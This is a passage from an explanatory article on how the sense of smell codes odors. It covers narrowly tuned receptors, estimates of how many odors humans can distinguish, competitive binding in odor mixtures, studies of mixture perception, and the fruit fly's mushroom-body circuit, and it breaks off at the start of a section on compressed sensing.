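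The second case is a pheromone, a chemical with which animals of one species affect each other's behavior. Male flies produce cis-vaccenyl acetate, which discourages other males from courting them and makes females more receptive. Amina Kurtovic, Alexandre Widmer and Barry Dickson (2007) showed that it acts through the receptor Or67d. Males without the receptor courted other males. The team then replaced Or67d with a moth receptor, so that the same neurons responded to the moth's pheromone, and concluded that the firing of this one class of neurons is necessary and sufficient for the flies' behavioral response. The neurons still affected mating when a different molecule activated them, so their effect came from their connections to the rest of the brain, and the receptor only determined which molecule activated them.

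Saad and colleagues suggest why animals have both kinds of channel. A predator's odor or a pheromone calls for a fast, reliable response, which a dedicated circuit can provide. An animal could not grow a dedicated circuit for each of the millions of other odorants it might meet, so it relies on combinations of receptors to identify them.

For many other narrow receptors, the evidence covers only the first half of the definition. The spruce bark beetle's most abundant antennal receptor was tested with 64 compounds that matter to the beetle and responded only to the ketone lanierone, even though several of the others were similar molecules (*Eurasian spruce bark beetle detects lanierone*). The experiment does not show what the beetle's brain does with the signal.

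### Human receptors with one main odorant

Human receptors vary as much in breadth as the fly's. OR2W1 responds to 71 of 187 key food odorants. Key food odorants are the small fraction of the more than 10,000 odorants in food that largely determine how foods smell. OR7D4 is much narrower. In cultured cells, it responded to androstenone and one related steroid but to none of 64 other odorants, according to Dikeçligil and Gottfried. Emter, Merillat and colleagues (2024), at the fragrance company Givaudan, tested three musk receptors on 440 compounds and found that they responded only to musky ones.

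Whether a receptor appears exclusive depends on which odorants were tested. *Decoding Sulfur-Containing Aroma Compounds in Foods*, a 2026 review, states that OR2M3 responds exclusively to one odorant found in onions. The same passage reports the receptor's sensitivity to versions of that molecule with one carbon more or one fewer. Among the important food odorants, OR2M3 responds to only one, but it also responds to a few close chemical relatives of that odorant.

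A receptor can be both broad and selective. OR1A1 responded to 23 of 202 compounds, but it was about a hundred times more sensitive to one of them, an odorant found in aged wine and tea, than to any other. At a low enough concentration, only that odorant would activate it.

In the walnut experiment, Hopf and colleagues screened 766 variants of human receptors with the trienal, and only OR2J2 and one of its variants responded. The trienal's column in the matrix therefore has one entry, apart from receptors that did not work in the assay, but the row for OR2J2 has 47. The brain cannot infer from OR2J2's activity alone that the trienal is present, because a larger amount of one of the other 46 odorants could produce the same response. A labelled line requires a narrow row, whereas a narrow column means only that detecting the odorant depends on one receptor. Amoore's specific anosmias could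 also arise from this dependence, without labelled lines. For isovaleric acid, one of Amoore's own examples, variants that disable the receptor OR11H7P are associated with a higher detection threshold.

In October 2025, Givaudan's researchers published *Decoding human olfaction by high heterologous expression of odorant receptors detecting signature odorants* in *Current Biology*. The paper seemed to many readers to challenge the combinatorial account. "Heterologous expression" means getting cells of another kind to produce the receptors. The team modified all of the roughly 400 human receptors so that cultured cells would produce more of them, and gave results for 20. They argued that some odorants with a distinctive smell mainly activate one receptor. Personal Care Insights' *Givaudan scent receptor research unlocks unexplored molecules for fragrance* reports the company's view that the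 work gives researchers an up-to-date way to study smell, based on how sensitive and selective each receptor is.

Part of this finding has independent support. Hopf and colleagues note that the Givaudan study confirmed OR8D1 as a receptor for sotolon, which smells of fenugreek and combines with the trienal to make the smell of walnuts. Geneticists have also linked nearly twenty human receptors to differences in how sensitive people are to particular odorants or how intense they find them. At low concentrations, detection may well depend mostly on the most sensitive receptor.

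These findings are much weaker evidence about how smell in general is coded. Twenty receptors are a twentieth of the human set, and receptors that respond much more strongly to one odorant than to others are the most likely to yield a result worth reporting. A claim that an odorant "mainly" activates one receptor may also hold only over a range of concentrations, since other receptors may respond at higher doses. The findings also concern only the columns, which show the receptors that respond to each odorant. Even if every odorant had one receptor that responded best, the rows would still be ambiguous, because there are far more odorants than receptors and the brain could not always tell from one receptor's response which odorant was present.

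The best way to test what a dominant receptor contributes is to study people who lack it. Takase, Shirai and colleagues (2025) did this for ambroxide in *An odorant receptor for a key odor constituent of ambergris*. Ambroxide is a main component of the smell of ambergris, a perfume ingredient that forms in the gut of sperm whales. They exposed 378 human receptors, more than 95 percent of the intact set, to ambroxide, and only OR7A17 responded above their threshold. A purified sample activated it as well as the commercial one, so the response was not due to an impurity. In a varied panel of odorants, only two others activated the receptor, and both had a similar structure to ambroxide. Most other odorants described as having an amber note had no effect, so OR7A17 does not detect amber smells in general.

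Many people carry a version of the OR7A17 gene whose receptor did not respond to ambroxide in the cell tests. The share with two such copies ranges from zero in a Kenyan population to half among Southern Han Chinese. Takase and colleagues recruited 31 Japanese volunteers, 12 of whom had no working copy. Ten of those 12 could still smell ambroxide, which they should not have been able to do if OR7A17 were its only receptor. The other two could not detect it at the highest concentration. People with and without a working copy did not differ significantly in sensitivity or in how intense they found the smell. Those with a working copy found it pleasant, while those without one rated it significantly less pleasant. The receptor gene accounted for 14.7 percent of the variation in these pleasantness ratings, compared with 3.1 percent for sex and 0.4 percent for age.

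Takase and colleagues screened nearly all human odorant receptors and found one that clearly responded to ambroxide, but most of the volunteers without that receptor could still smell it. They infer that at least one other receptor detects ambroxide and does not work in the cells they used. Other odorants that seem to have a single receptor may likewise have more that screens missed. The study also shows that a single receptor can affect one aspect of an odor, here its pleasantness, without being needed to detect it. With 31 people, though, the study could easily have missed a modest effect on sensitivity.

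### How many odors can 400 receptors distinguish?

A nose can produce far fewer patterns of receptor activity than popular accounts of the combinatorial code often suggest. They count every possible combination of 400 receptor types, each either on or off, which gives $2^{400}$, or about $2.6 \times 10^{120}$.

If each receptor switches on when an odorant reaches a certain concentration and stays on at all higher ones, the 400 receptors join one after another as the odorant gets stronger. A single odorant can therefore produce at most 401 patterns, from none active to all active. There may be billions of possible volatile molecules, but even ten billion, each at every possible strength, would give at most about four trillion patterns. Mixtures add a limited number more. If the effects of two odorants on a receptor add up, each receptor's threshold is a straight line on a graph of the two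 amounts. The 400 lines divide the graph into at most 80,201 regions, one for each on-off pattern that a blend of the two could produce.

Random error reduces the total less than one might expect. If up to 20 of the 400 receptors could give a wrong reading, patterns would have to differ in at least 41 places to be safely told apart, and there would still be room in principle for up to about $10^{87}$ of them. The main restriction comes from chemistry. Similar receptors tend to respond to the same molecules, so the columns of the response matrix occupy a small part of the space of possible patterns. (Counting on-off patterns also leaves something out, since receptors respond to different degrees.)

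Experiments on people have not settled the number either. Caroline Bushdid and colleagues (2014) made mixtures of up to 30 ingredients from a stock of 128 odorants. Volunteers smelled three vials, two of them identical, and tried to pick the odd one out. They did worse when the mixtures shared more ingredients, and the team estimated that people stop being able to tell two mixtures apart when they share about half their ingredients. There are about $1.5 \times 10^{29}$ ways to choose 30 ingredients from 128. The team divided this by about $10^{17}$, the number of mixtures too similar to a given mixture to be distinguished from it, and concluded that humans can discriminate at least 1.72 trillion odors.

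Markus Meister (2015), in *On the dimensionality of odor space*, argued that the claim was wrong because of the mathematics used to extrapolate from a small sample to the total. The calculation treats each ingredient as if it added its own dimension to what people smell.

A hypothetical nose shows the problem with the trillion-odor calculation. Suppose half of the 128 odorants count as plus one and half as minus one, and the nose registers only a mixture's total. It can tell two mixtures apart if their totals differ by at least 4. When two mixtures of 30 odorants share half their ingredients, it will succeed about 58 percent of the time. Applying the calculation to that success rate would give well over a trillion distinguishable smells. But the totals run from −30 to 30, so the nose can distinguish at most 16.

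In a separate objection, Richard Gerkin and Jason Castro (2015) showed that small changes in the analytical choices of Bushdid and colleagues could raise or lower the estimate by tens of orders of magnitude. They also showed that the formula gives an upper bound on the number of odors, although the team had presented the result as a lower bound. The human nose almost certainly distinguishes many more odors than it has receptor types, as Kurian and colleagues also maintain, but nobody knows how many more.

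## Since 1989: what can be recovered from a mixture

Bushdid's volunteers had to tell mixtures apart, but they were not asked to identify the ingredients. That task is harder, and is often considered hopeless by smell. This view rests on four claims: a receptor's response to a mixture is not the sum of its responses to the ingredients; the amount of each ingredient cannot be recovered from that response; people cannot name the ingredients of most things they smell; and nobody can predict what a blend will smell like from the smells of its parts.

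Any of these claims could be true while the others are false. Both claims about receptors have strong evidence, although responses come much closer to being additive at low doses. People struggle to name more than three or four ingredients, but this does not mean the nose has lost the information. Experiments reported in 2025 and 2026 cast doubt on the claim that blends are unpredictable.

### Competition for a receptor

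In the simplest picture, a receptor holds one odorant molecule at a time. The odorants in a mixture then compete for it, and a molecule that occupies the receptor without activating it keeps out molecules that would. Such a molecule is an antagonist. Singh, Murphy and colleagues (2018), in *A competitive binding model predicts nonlinear responses of olfactory receptors*, turned this picture into a formula. On a scale where 1 is the strongest response a receptor can give, its response to a mixture is

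$$R = \frac{\sum_i e_i\,c_i/K_i}{1+\sum_i c_i/K_i}.$$

The sums run over all the odorants present. $c_i$ is the concentration of odorant $i$, and $K_i$ is the concentration at which it would occupy half of the receptors on its own. $e_i$ is its efficacy, the degree to which it activates the receptor once bound. Efficacy is 1 for full activation and 0 for a pure antagonist, so an antagonist adds nothing to the numerator but still increases the denominator. With only one odorant present, the formula reduces to the binding curve that explains why receptors respond to more odorants at higher doses.

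Suppose odorant A activates a receptor fully, with $e = 1$ and $K = 1$. At a concentration of 1, it produces a response of $1/(1+1)$, or 0.5. Adding an antagonist B, with $e = 0$ and $K = 1$, at a concentration of 2 lowers the response to $1/(1+1+2)$, or 0.25. B alone produces no response, so if responses added up, the mixture would still give 0.5.

Additivity can fail without an antagonist. Two odorants with $e = 1$ and $K = 1$ each produce a response of 0.5 at a concentration of 1, but together they produce two-thirds, which is less than their sum of 1. Under this formula, a mixture never produces more than the sum of the separate responses, because each ingredient enlarges the denominator for the others. The shortfall nearly disappears at low doses. If each odorant has a concentration of 0.05, the separate responses add up to 0.095 and the mixture produces 0.091.

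Singh and colleagues tested the formula on 18 human and mouse receptors in cultured cells. They measured each receptor's response to eugenol, coumarin and acetophenone separately, estimated $K$ and $e$ from these curves, and predicted the responses to 21 mixtures of two or three of the odorants. The error was below 33 percent for 15 of the receptors and between 48 and 70 percent for the other three. The researchers also gave two broadly tuned receptors mixtures of 12 odorants. The formula's error was 35 percent for the mouse receptor Olfr168 and 55 percent for the human receptor OR2W1, compared with 302 and 88 percent for a simple sum.

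The formula clearly predicts better than addition, but the 12-odorant test is weaker evidence on whether the details of each odorant matter. When Singh and colleagues replaced the ingredients' response curves with those of randomly chosen odorants, the error for Olfr168 was still only 40 percent. Most of the improvement for that receptor therefore came from using a response that levels off, whatever the odorants were. The details mattered more for OR2W1. After the team used some of the mixtures to refine its estimates, the error was below 25 percent with the right curves and 57 percent with random ones.

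The same shortfall appears in living animals. *A Matter of Mixture*, a news article from Harvard's Department of Molecular and Cellular Biology, describes work by Joseph Zak, Venkatesh Murthy and colleagues, who imaged sensory neurons in freely breathing mice. Mixtures generally produced weaker responses than the sum of the responses to their ingredients, and the shortfall tended to grow as the number of ingredients rose to a dozen. The article calls these interactions antagonistic, but a response below the sum does not prove that an odorant is an antagonist in the strict sense. Two odorants that each fully activate a receptor will also produce a combined response smaller than the sum of their separate responses.

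At the next stage, by contrast, *Olfactory bulb coding of odors, mixtures and sniffs is a linear sum* reports that mitral and tufted cells in anesthetized rats respond to a mixture of two odorants with roughly the sum of their responses to each. Concentration may explain some of the disagreement with the receptor recordings, because the odorants in these mixtures were at about 1 percent of saturated vapor. The claim that receptor responses don't add therefore applies to a particular range of concentrations.

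### A second receptor

The receptor in the worked example has a response of 0.25 when A is at a concentration of 1 and B is at 2. It would have the same response to A alone at a concentration of one-third. Any mixture in which A's concentration is one-third of $1 + c_B$ gives 0.25, so this receptor's response does not determine how much A is present.

Now add a second receptor that B activates, again with $e = 1$ and $K = 1$, and that A does not bind.

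| In the air | Receptor 1 | Receptor 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A at 1 | 0.50 | 0 |
| A at 1, B at 2 | 0.25 | 0.67 |
| A at 1/3 | 0.25 | 0 |

Receptor 2 responds differently to the two cases that produce the same response in receptor 1. Its response also gives the concentration of B, because a response of two-thirds requires a concentration of 2. Putting that value into the formula for receptor 1 gives a concentration of 1 for A.

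The method extends to any number of odorants. Multiplying out the competitive-binding formula and collecting terms gives

$$\sum_i (e_i - R)\,\frac{c_i}{K_i} = R.$$

Once $R$ has been measured, this is a linear equation in the unknown concentrations. Each receptor type gives one equation, just as it would if responses added up. An observer who knows every $e$ and $K$ can find the amounts of ten odorants from the responses of ten receptor types, provided that the equations are independent. Competition therefore makes the responses non-additive but does not by itself destroy information about the ingredients.

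Saturation does more harm because it magnifies measurement errors. For a single odorant that can fully activate a receptor, the concentration is $K$ times $R/(1-R)$. A response of 0.95 then means a concentration of 19 times $K$, while 0.96 means 24 times $K$, so a measurement error of about 1 percent produces an error of about 25 percent in the concentration. Antagonists can reduce this problem by keeping receptors from saturating. The model that led Murthy and colleagues to their mouse experiments predicted that if antagonism is common, a complex mixture leaves the receptors unsaturated and the odorants in it remain identifiable.

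The calculation also assumes that the observer knows in advance how every odorant acts on every receptor. A chemist could measure these values, while an animal would have to inherit or learn some substitute, and only recordings from later brain stages can show how well it does so. (In artificial networks, features can also disturb one another's readings, but mainly because their directions overlap, and not because they compete for a binding site.)

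### Mixtures across the mouse's receptors

Most experiments on mixtures follow a few receptors or a patch of tissue. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Stable olfactory receptor activation across odor complexity*, surveyed all of the mouse's receptor types. An active sensory neuron attaches phosphate to a protein in its ribosomes, the structures that build proteins from RNA. The researchers exposed mice to an odor for 90 minutes, extracted the phosphate-carrying ribosomes, and sequenced the RNA attached to them. Because each neuron expresses one receptor type, an excess of one receptor's RNA indicates that neurons of that type responded.

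Each group had three mice. Some groups smelled a single odorant and others a mixture of two. The researchers also used a floral fragrance with 31 compounds, a mint fragrance with 34, and a blend of the two. They counted a receptor as active if its signal at least doubled and the p-value was 0.05 or less.

| Mixture | Active for first ingredient | Active for second ingredient | Active for mixture | Active for both ingredients but not mixture | Active for mixture only |
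|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acetophenone and decanal | 150 | 67 | 60 | 14 | 7 |
| Octanal and cis-3-hexenol | 178 | 84 | 92 | 31 | 36 |
| Floral and mint | 73 | 82 | 76 | 0 | 0 |

Kim and colleagues conclude that receptors respond to most mixtures much as if their responses to the ingredients added up. Across the full set of receptors, the measured response to a mixture correlated highly with a linear combination of the responses to its ingredients. The mixture's response pattern also lay between those of its ingredients, in roughly the direction of their sum but closer to the no-odor control.

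The counts in the table look much less linear. Of the 150 receptors active for acetophenone, 138 missed the cutoff when decanal was present, while 52 of the 67 active for decanal still passed it in the mixture. The cutoff can produce changes like these. A receptor whose signal rises 2.1-fold for one odorant and 1.9-fold for the mixture moves from active to inactive, although its response has hardly changed. If two odorants each raise a receptor's signal by 60 percent, neither response passes the cutoff but their sum does, so the receptor would appear to respond only to the mixture. With three mice per group, chance variation in the p-values will also move some receptors across the cutoff.

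Kim and colleagues suggest that antagonism or competition for the binding site may explain the receptors that fell silent. Competition would work for a receptor that responds to only one of the two ingredients, because the other could block it. It cannot explain the 14 and 31 receptors that responded to both ingredients and not to the mixture. Let $R_A$ and $R_B$ be a receptor's responses to two odorants separately, and let $a$ and $b$ be their concentrations divided by their $K$ values. If the mixture contains each odorant at half strength, the competitive-binding formula gives

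$$R = \frac{(1+a)R_A + (1+b)R_B}{(1+a)+(1+b)}.$$

This is a weighted average of the two separate responses, so it can't be lower than the weaker one. At full strength, the response is even higher. If those 45 receptors really did stop responding, something other than simple competition must be responsible. Singh and colleagues show that a mixture can produce a smaller response than either ingredient alone if one odorant's binding promotes the binding of the other.

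Another possible explanation is the dose. The single odorants were undiluted, and Gesteland's frog neurons fell silent at concentrations well above the level they responded to best. Kim and colleagues warn of ceiling effects and of poor control over how much of each odorant reached the air. Chemical reactions in the liquid cannot account for most of the results, because placing the two odorants on separate papers about a millimeter apart gave nearly the same pattern as mixing the liquids.

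The number of active receptors did not grow with the number of compounds. It averaged about 120 for the four single odorants, 76 for the two binary mixtures and 77 for the three fragrances. These differences were not statistically significant, but with so few stimuli, a real difference could have gone undetected. One fragrance of more than 30 compounds activated fewer receptors than octanal alone. A fragrance contains less of each compound than an undiluted odorant does, and this alone would reduce the count.

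### Naming the ingredients

The best-known limit on what people can recover from a mixture comes from *The capacity of humans to identify odors in mixtures* (Laing and Francis, 1989). *The analysis of odor mixtures by humans* (Jinks and Laing, 2001) cites that study for a maximum of three to four components. Jinks and Laing also asked 14 people to attend to particular odorants in stimuli with one to four components, and again found that people had substantial difficulty.

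*Influence of Training and Experience on the Perception of Multicomponent Odor Mixtures* (1996) describes a test of whether a lack of practice explained the limit. Ten trained women and eight professional perfumers and flavorists took part. The test used seven common odorants that smelled unlike one another and were equally strong, so that none would drown out the rest. Expertise does not seem to have removed the limit, because Laing and Jinks still concluded in a 2001 review, *Psychophysical Analysis of Complex Odor Mixtures*, that people can identify no more than three odors in a mixture.

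People do much better with two ingredients. Ma, Tang and colleagues (2021), in *Perceptual interactions among food odors*, studied 222 pairs of food odorants, and trained assessors could perceive both components in almost every pair. The assessors' task was also easier than naming, since they rated how strongly they smelled each component and did not have to identify them.

To name the ingredients of a mixture, a person has to separate several smells, recognize each one and find a word for it. When someone fails, the results don't show which step went wrong. Experiments on mice removed the need for words. Dan Rokni and colleagues (2014) trained mice to report whether a target odorant was present in mixtures of up to 14 odorants drawn from a set of 16. The other odorants changed unpredictably from trial to trial, so the mice could not memorize whole mixtures. The mice learned the task readily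 and performed well above chance even with the largest mixtures, though less accurately than with small ones.

The team also imaged the glomeruli that each odorant activated. Mice made more errors when the background odorants activated the same glomeruli as the target. This is expected if similar columns in the response matrix, and not just the number of ingredients, make an odorant hard to find.

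These results show that a mammal's nose can preserve information about one ingredient in a mixture of far more than four, although they do not prove that people could perform the same task. Checking for a known target takes one yes-or-no decision, whereas the people in Laing's experiments had to identify every ingredient at once, so the human limit cannot be taken as a measure of what the receptors preserve.

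### Walnuts and the averaging rule

Some blends seem to have a smell of their own, and fresh walnuts are one of the clearest examples. In *Sotolon and (2E,4E,6Z)-Nona-2,4,6-trienal…* (2023), food chemists report 50 compounds with a noticeable odor in the kernels, 17 of them at concentrations high enough for people to detect. They then mixed these compounds, leaving some out, and found that a mixture of just two best represented the walnut aroma. These were sotolon, which smells of fenugreek, and the trienal, which smells of oatmeal. Raising both to ten times their natural concentration made the walnut character stronger.

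In November 2026, Hopf and colleagues, whose screen matched the trienal with the receptor OR2J2, reported how the two odorants interact. One activates its own receptor and also weakens the signal from the other's receptor (idw, *How Does the Nose Recognize Walnuts?*, 2026). According to the study's title, walnut aroma is coded through allosterism, in which a molecule changes a receptor's response by binding away from the main binding site. The simple competition formula would not cover this, but Singh and colleagues describe how to extend it to such interactions.

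The receptor experiment shows that the two odorants' effects on a receptor do not add up, but a non-additive response can still be predictable, as when the competition formula predicts it. The experiment therefore does not show that nobody could have predicted the smell of walnuts from fenugreek and oatmeal. A blend can also have a new quality and still be predictable. Red and green light together look yellow, and people see no red or green in it, but the rules of color mixing predict the match.

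*Predicting Odor Mixture Character from Chemical Structure* (Mainland, 2026) tested a comparably simple rule for smell, that a mixture's profile is the average of its ingredients' profiles. A trained panel rated the qualities of 144 odorants and of 432 mixtures made from them. The rule explained nearly all the mixtures, nearly as accurately as noise in the ratings allowed. It worked equally well for mixtures that earlier researchers had called emergent because they seemed to have qualities their ingredients lacked.

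Suppose a panel rates the fenugreek and oatmeal notes of a smell from 0 to 100. Sotolon might score 80 and 0, and the trienal 0 and 80. The averaging rule would predict 40 and 40 for the blend. If the panel gave those scores, the rule would have succeeded, even if everyone also said the blend smelled of walnuts. But if "walnut" were on the rating sheet and each odorant alone scored zero on it, the rule would predict a walnut score of zero and be wrong. Whether a blend counts as emergent can therefore depend on the words the panel is given to describe it, just as the apparent breadth of a receptor depends on the odorants in the matrix.

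Mainland's test on foods depends less on the choice of words. Flavor chemists reconstruct a food's aroma by measuring its important odorants and mixing them in the same amounts. Mainland used the averaging rule to design alternative mixtures for 24 foods with published reconstructions. For 18 of them, the new mixture was closer to the food's aroma. This is strong evidence that the rule is useful for real smells, although a mixture can match an aroma closely without reproducing everything about it.

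An averaging rule for perception is compatible with competition at receptors. When two odorants are mixed, each at half strength, the competition formula gives a weighted average of the receptor's responses to each one alone, as the calculation for the silent mouse receptors showed. The brain processes these signals much further before a smell is perceived, so competition is only one possible source of the rule. Still, non-additive receptor responses don't imply that a mixture's smell will be unpredictable.

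Averaging would also explain olfactory white. Tali Weiss and colleagues (2012) chose 86 odorants that covered a wide range of smells and diluted them to about equal strength. They made pairs of mixtures with no ingredients in common and asked people how similar each pair smelled. The more ingredients each mixture had, the more alike the pair seemed. With about 30 ingredients or more, most mixtures smelled much the same, which the team compared to white light. People who had learned a made-up name, "Laurax", for one mixture of 40 odorants tended to apply it to other large mixtures.

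If each mixture's profile is the average of the profiles of $n$ randomly chosen ingredients, the typical difference between two mixtures shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. With four ingredients it is half the difference between two single odorants, and with 30 it is about 18 percent. Two large mixtures can therefore smell alike even if they have no molecules in common. People could predict the smell of both without being able to list the ingredients of either. The effect depends on the ingredients being varied and equally strong. Coffee has hundreds of compounds but does not smell white, because a few of them dominate. Mixtures that smell alike can still be distinguishable, since Bushdid's volunteers could often pick the odd one out among mixtures of 30 odorants.

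### How strong a mixture smells

A plain average gives every ingredient the same weight, which cannot be right when one is much stronger than the rest. Predicting a natural odor therefore requires a way to predict strength. In *A quantitative framework for predicting odor intensity across molecule and mixtures*, Pellegrino, Samoilova and colleagues (2025) asked trained panelists to rate 62 odorants, each at seven or more concentrations. The researchers delivered the odorants in sealed bags because a person sniffing an open jar also inhales an unknown amount of room air.

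Concentration alone was a poor guide to how strong an odor smelled. Acetophenone smelled stronger than 2-heptanone at low concentrations but weaker at high ones. The panel then rated 260 mixtures, of which 216 had two ingredients and the largest had ten. Most smelled weaker than their strongest ingredient did alone, so using that ingredient's strength overestimated the mixture's, as did adding the strengths of all the ingredients.

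Ma and colleagues found that a pair of food odorants usually smelled about as strong as its stronger component alone. The choice of mixtures may explain part of the difference between their result and that of Pellegrino and colleagues, who deliberately included many mixtures with strong ingredients, for which the existing formulas disagreed most.

The formula that predicted strength best was based on the assumption that people judge it early in a sniff, when the concentration in the nose is about a fifth of that in the air outside. It takes a weighted average of how strong each ingredient would smell at that lower concentration. Its predictions correlated with the panel's ratings at 0.85. A neural network trained on the ingredients' chemical properties and concentrations also predicted the strength of mixtures outside its training data, with a typical error of 7.5 points. The strength of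 a mixture is therefore fairly predictable from its ingredients, although it is not the sum of their strengths.

These predictions also help to find the few compounds that matter to a food's aroma. Chemists usually do this by leaving out one compound at a time and asking people whether the aroma has changed. Pellegrino and colleagues simulated such omissions for published food aromas. The predicted loss of strength correlated with the test results at 0.55, compared with 0.45 for predictions based on each compound's strength alone.

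### The 2026 mixture challenge

*A semantic-based community model for high-fidelity tuning of olfactory mixture distances* (Satarifard, Sisson and colleagues, 2026) describes the result of a public competition in which 26 teams tried to predict how different two mixtures would smell. The competition was a DREAM challenge, one of a series of open prediction contests in biology. The organizers gave the teams 507 measured differences between pairs of mixtures, on a scale from 0 (indistinguishable) to 1 (as different as possible), and asked them to predict the differences for 46 hidden pairs.

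Four teams tied for first place. The organizers averaged the predictions of the six best models, and these averages correlated with human judgments at 0.57. A version that used only semantic features, which are descriptions of each ingredient's smell such as "fruity" or "green", did slightly better, at 0.61. The models predicted these descriptions from the structure of single molecules. Without semantic features, the correlation fell to 0.41. On 50 newly made pairs, the semantic-only version reached 0.54, and the version without semantic features did little better than chance.

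The results support the conclusion that descriptions of the ingredients contain much of the information needed to compare two blends. They give less support to Satarifard and colleagues' broader inference that perceiving mixtures may not require different principles from perceiving single molecules. A correlation of 0.61 accounts for only about 37 percent of the variation in people's judgments. When the same people rated the 50 new pairs twice, their average ratings correlated at 0.74, so the models have room to improve.

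The overall correlation of 0.57 also somewhat overstates the combined model's accuracy. The hidden set contained three kinds of pairs, some random and others designed to smell alike, and the correlation within each kind was between 0.38 and 0.45. Part of the model's success therefore came from telling the kinds apart. Mainland is an author of both this study and the one on intensity, so the recent evidence for predictable mixtures comes from overlapping groups of researchers. Most of the training data used ingredients of equal strength, unlike real odors, and the test mixtures drew on a limited range of molecules. No one yet knows whether the models would work for mixtures of molecules absent from the training data.

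## Since 2000: how the brain reads the receptor pattern

The models in the mixture challenge could use descriptions of every ingredient, but a brain must guide the animal's response using only the activity of its receptors. Researchers understand this process best in the fruit fly, whose olfactory circuit is small enough to map connection by connection. The circuit first pools the signals from each receptor type, then scales them according to the total activity and spreads them over a much larger set of cells.

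### Pooling and normalization

A fly has about 1,200 olfactory sensory neurons on each side of its head, according to *Induction of aversive learning through thermogenetic activation of Kenyon cell ensembles*. Their axons end in about 50 glomeruli, so each glomerulus pools the signals of 24 neurons on average. If the random errors of these neurons are independent, averaging reduces the error by a factor of $\sqrt{24}$, or about five. Pooling cannot help distinguish two odorants that affect a receptor type equally, because they will affect all 24 neurons equally.

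Inhibition between glomeruli then adjusts the signals. In *Divisive Normalization in Olfactory Population Codes*, Olsen, Bhandawat and Wilson (2010) varied a glomerulus's own input separately from the activity around it. They mixed "private" odors, which activate only one type of sensory neuron, with a "public" odor that activates many types but not the one under study. The public odor weakened the response of the glomerulus's projection neurons. Drugs that block the inhibitory transmitter GABA removed the effect.

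A short formula described the results:

$$P = R_{\max}\,\frac{r^{1.5}}{r^{1.5}+\sigma^{1.5}+s^{1.5}}.$$

$P$ is the projection neuron's firing rate and $r$ is the rate of the sensory neurons that feed it. $\sigma$ is the input that produces half the maximum response when the other glomeruli are quiet, and $s$ grows in proportion to the total activity of all the sensory neurons. The exponent is 1.5 because that value gave the best fit. As in the competitive-binding formula, other odorants in the air increase the denominator, but here the competition is between channels rather than between molecules at one receptor.

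Suppose $\sigma$ is 10. With no other activity, an input of 10 produces 50 percent of the maximum response and an input of 100 produces 97 percent. If other odorants raise $s$ to 20, these responses fall to 21 and 89 percent. Normalization therefore suppresses weak signals much more than strong ones. The researchers tested the formula on odors they had not used to build it, and it explained 95 percent of the variation in one glomerulus and 87 percent in another.

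Normalization helps because some odors activate nearly every channel strongly. In recordings from 24 receptor types and 176 stimuli, a single factor, roughly the strength of the stimulus, accounted for 49 percent of the variation. In simulated projection neurons, the figure was 52 percent without inhibition and 25 percent with normalization. Olsen and Wilson's group then simulated 176 threshold cells, each adjusted to respond to one stimulus. Without normalization, strong stimuli activated many cells tuned to other stimuli. Normalization eliminated most of these false responses and made similar cells better at recognizing an odor at three different concentrations.

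Normalization partly explains how a brain can recognize an odorant even though the set of active receptors changes with its concentration. Flies can also tell concentrations apart, which would be impossible if normalization removed all information about concentration. Olsen and colleagues suggest that the normalization is incomplete. In their simulation, the most intense stimuli still produced considerably larger responses than the weakest.

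### Two thousand Kenyon cells

About 150 projection neurons carry the normalized pattern from 51 glomeruli to the mushroom body, where it reaches about 2,000 Kenyon cells on each side of the brain. Li, Lindsey and colleagues (2020) report in *The connectome of the adult Drosophila mushroom body provides insights into function* that each Kenyon cell receives input from six projection neurons on average. A cell fires only when several of these inputs are active together, and feedback inhibition restrains the whole population, so an odor activates only a small percentage of the cells. A common estimate is 5 percent, or about 100 cells.

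Neuroscientists call such a stage an expansion layer. There are about 18 million ways to choose six glomeruli from 51, so the Kenyon cells sample about one combination in 9,000.

Two similar odors overlap less in this layer than in the glomeruli. Suppose each odor activates 25 of 50 glomeruli and 20 of these are the same. Suppose also that each Kenyon cell takes six inputs at random and fires only if all six are active, a stricter rule than the real one. Each odor then activates about one cell in 64, or 31 cells out of 2,000. A cell that fires for the first odor also fires for the second with a probability of $0.8^6$, or 26 percent, so the odors share 80 percent of their active glomeruli but only about eight of their 31 Kenyon cells. Unrelated odors, which would have about half their active glomeruli in common by chance, would share fewer than one Kenyon cell on average. The layer thus makes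 similar odors easier to separate while preserving information about which odors are similar.

Expansion also allows some decisions that a single threshold cell could not make directly from the receptors. In the example with three receptors and five odorants, no such cell could fire for both A and D but stay silent for both B and C. If an intermediate layer has a cell for each odorant, an output cell can do this by taking input only from the cells for A and D. But expansion cannot restore information that the receptors have lost. The mixture of A and D gave the same three readings as the mixture of B and C, so both mixtures would activate the same Kenyon cells, however many there were.

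Random wiring is a simple way to make cells sample different combinations of glomeruli. If many cells sampled the same combination, they would duplicate one another and the layer would behave like a smaller one. An animal also cannot know in advance which combinations will matter. Random sampling gives nearly every odor some cells that respond to it and to few other odors.

### How an odor acquires a value

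The Kenyon cells connect to output neurons that can make the fly approach or avoid an odor. Dopamine neurons signal reward or punishment, and if dopamine arrives while a Kenyon cell is active, the cell's connections to nearby output neurons usually weaken. Li and colleagues describe 15 compartments where this happens, each with its own dopamine and output neurons. The fly can learn that an odor predicts a shock by weakening the connections from the Kenyon cells that respond to it to the output neurons that promote approach, which leaves avoidance stronger.

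Sparse activity keeps such memories from interfering with one another. If each odor activates a random 100 of 2,000 cells, two unrelated odors share about five, so learning about one changes only 5 percent of the connections the other uses. If the fly stored the memory in connections from the glomeruli instead, with half the glomeruli active for each odor, the overlap would be 50 percent.

The rule for changing a connection does not depend on which odor activated the cell. Experimenters have tested this by activating cells without odors. *Induction of aversive learning through thermogenetic activation of Kenyon cell ensembles* describes flies with a heat-activated ion channel in random groups of Kenyon cells. The researchers warmed the flies to activate these cells, and the flies learned to associate the activity with punishment. *Stochastic and Arbitrarily Generated Input Patterns to the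 Mushroom Bodies* also reports that arbitrary patterns can serve as learned signals. A pattern of Kenyon cell activity therefore doesn't need an inborn meaning to acquire a value. The lateral horn, which serves innate behavior, is wired differently, with connections from the projection neurons that are much the same from fly to fly.

### Compressed sensing

A fly can learn to avoid an odor without knowing what is in it. Surprisingly, a mathematical theory called compressed sensing suggests that the receptor pattern may contain enough information to identify the ingredients.

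Let $x$ be a list of the amounts of $N$ possible odorants, with at most $K$ of them present. If responses add up, the readings of $M$ receptor types are

$$y = Ax,$$

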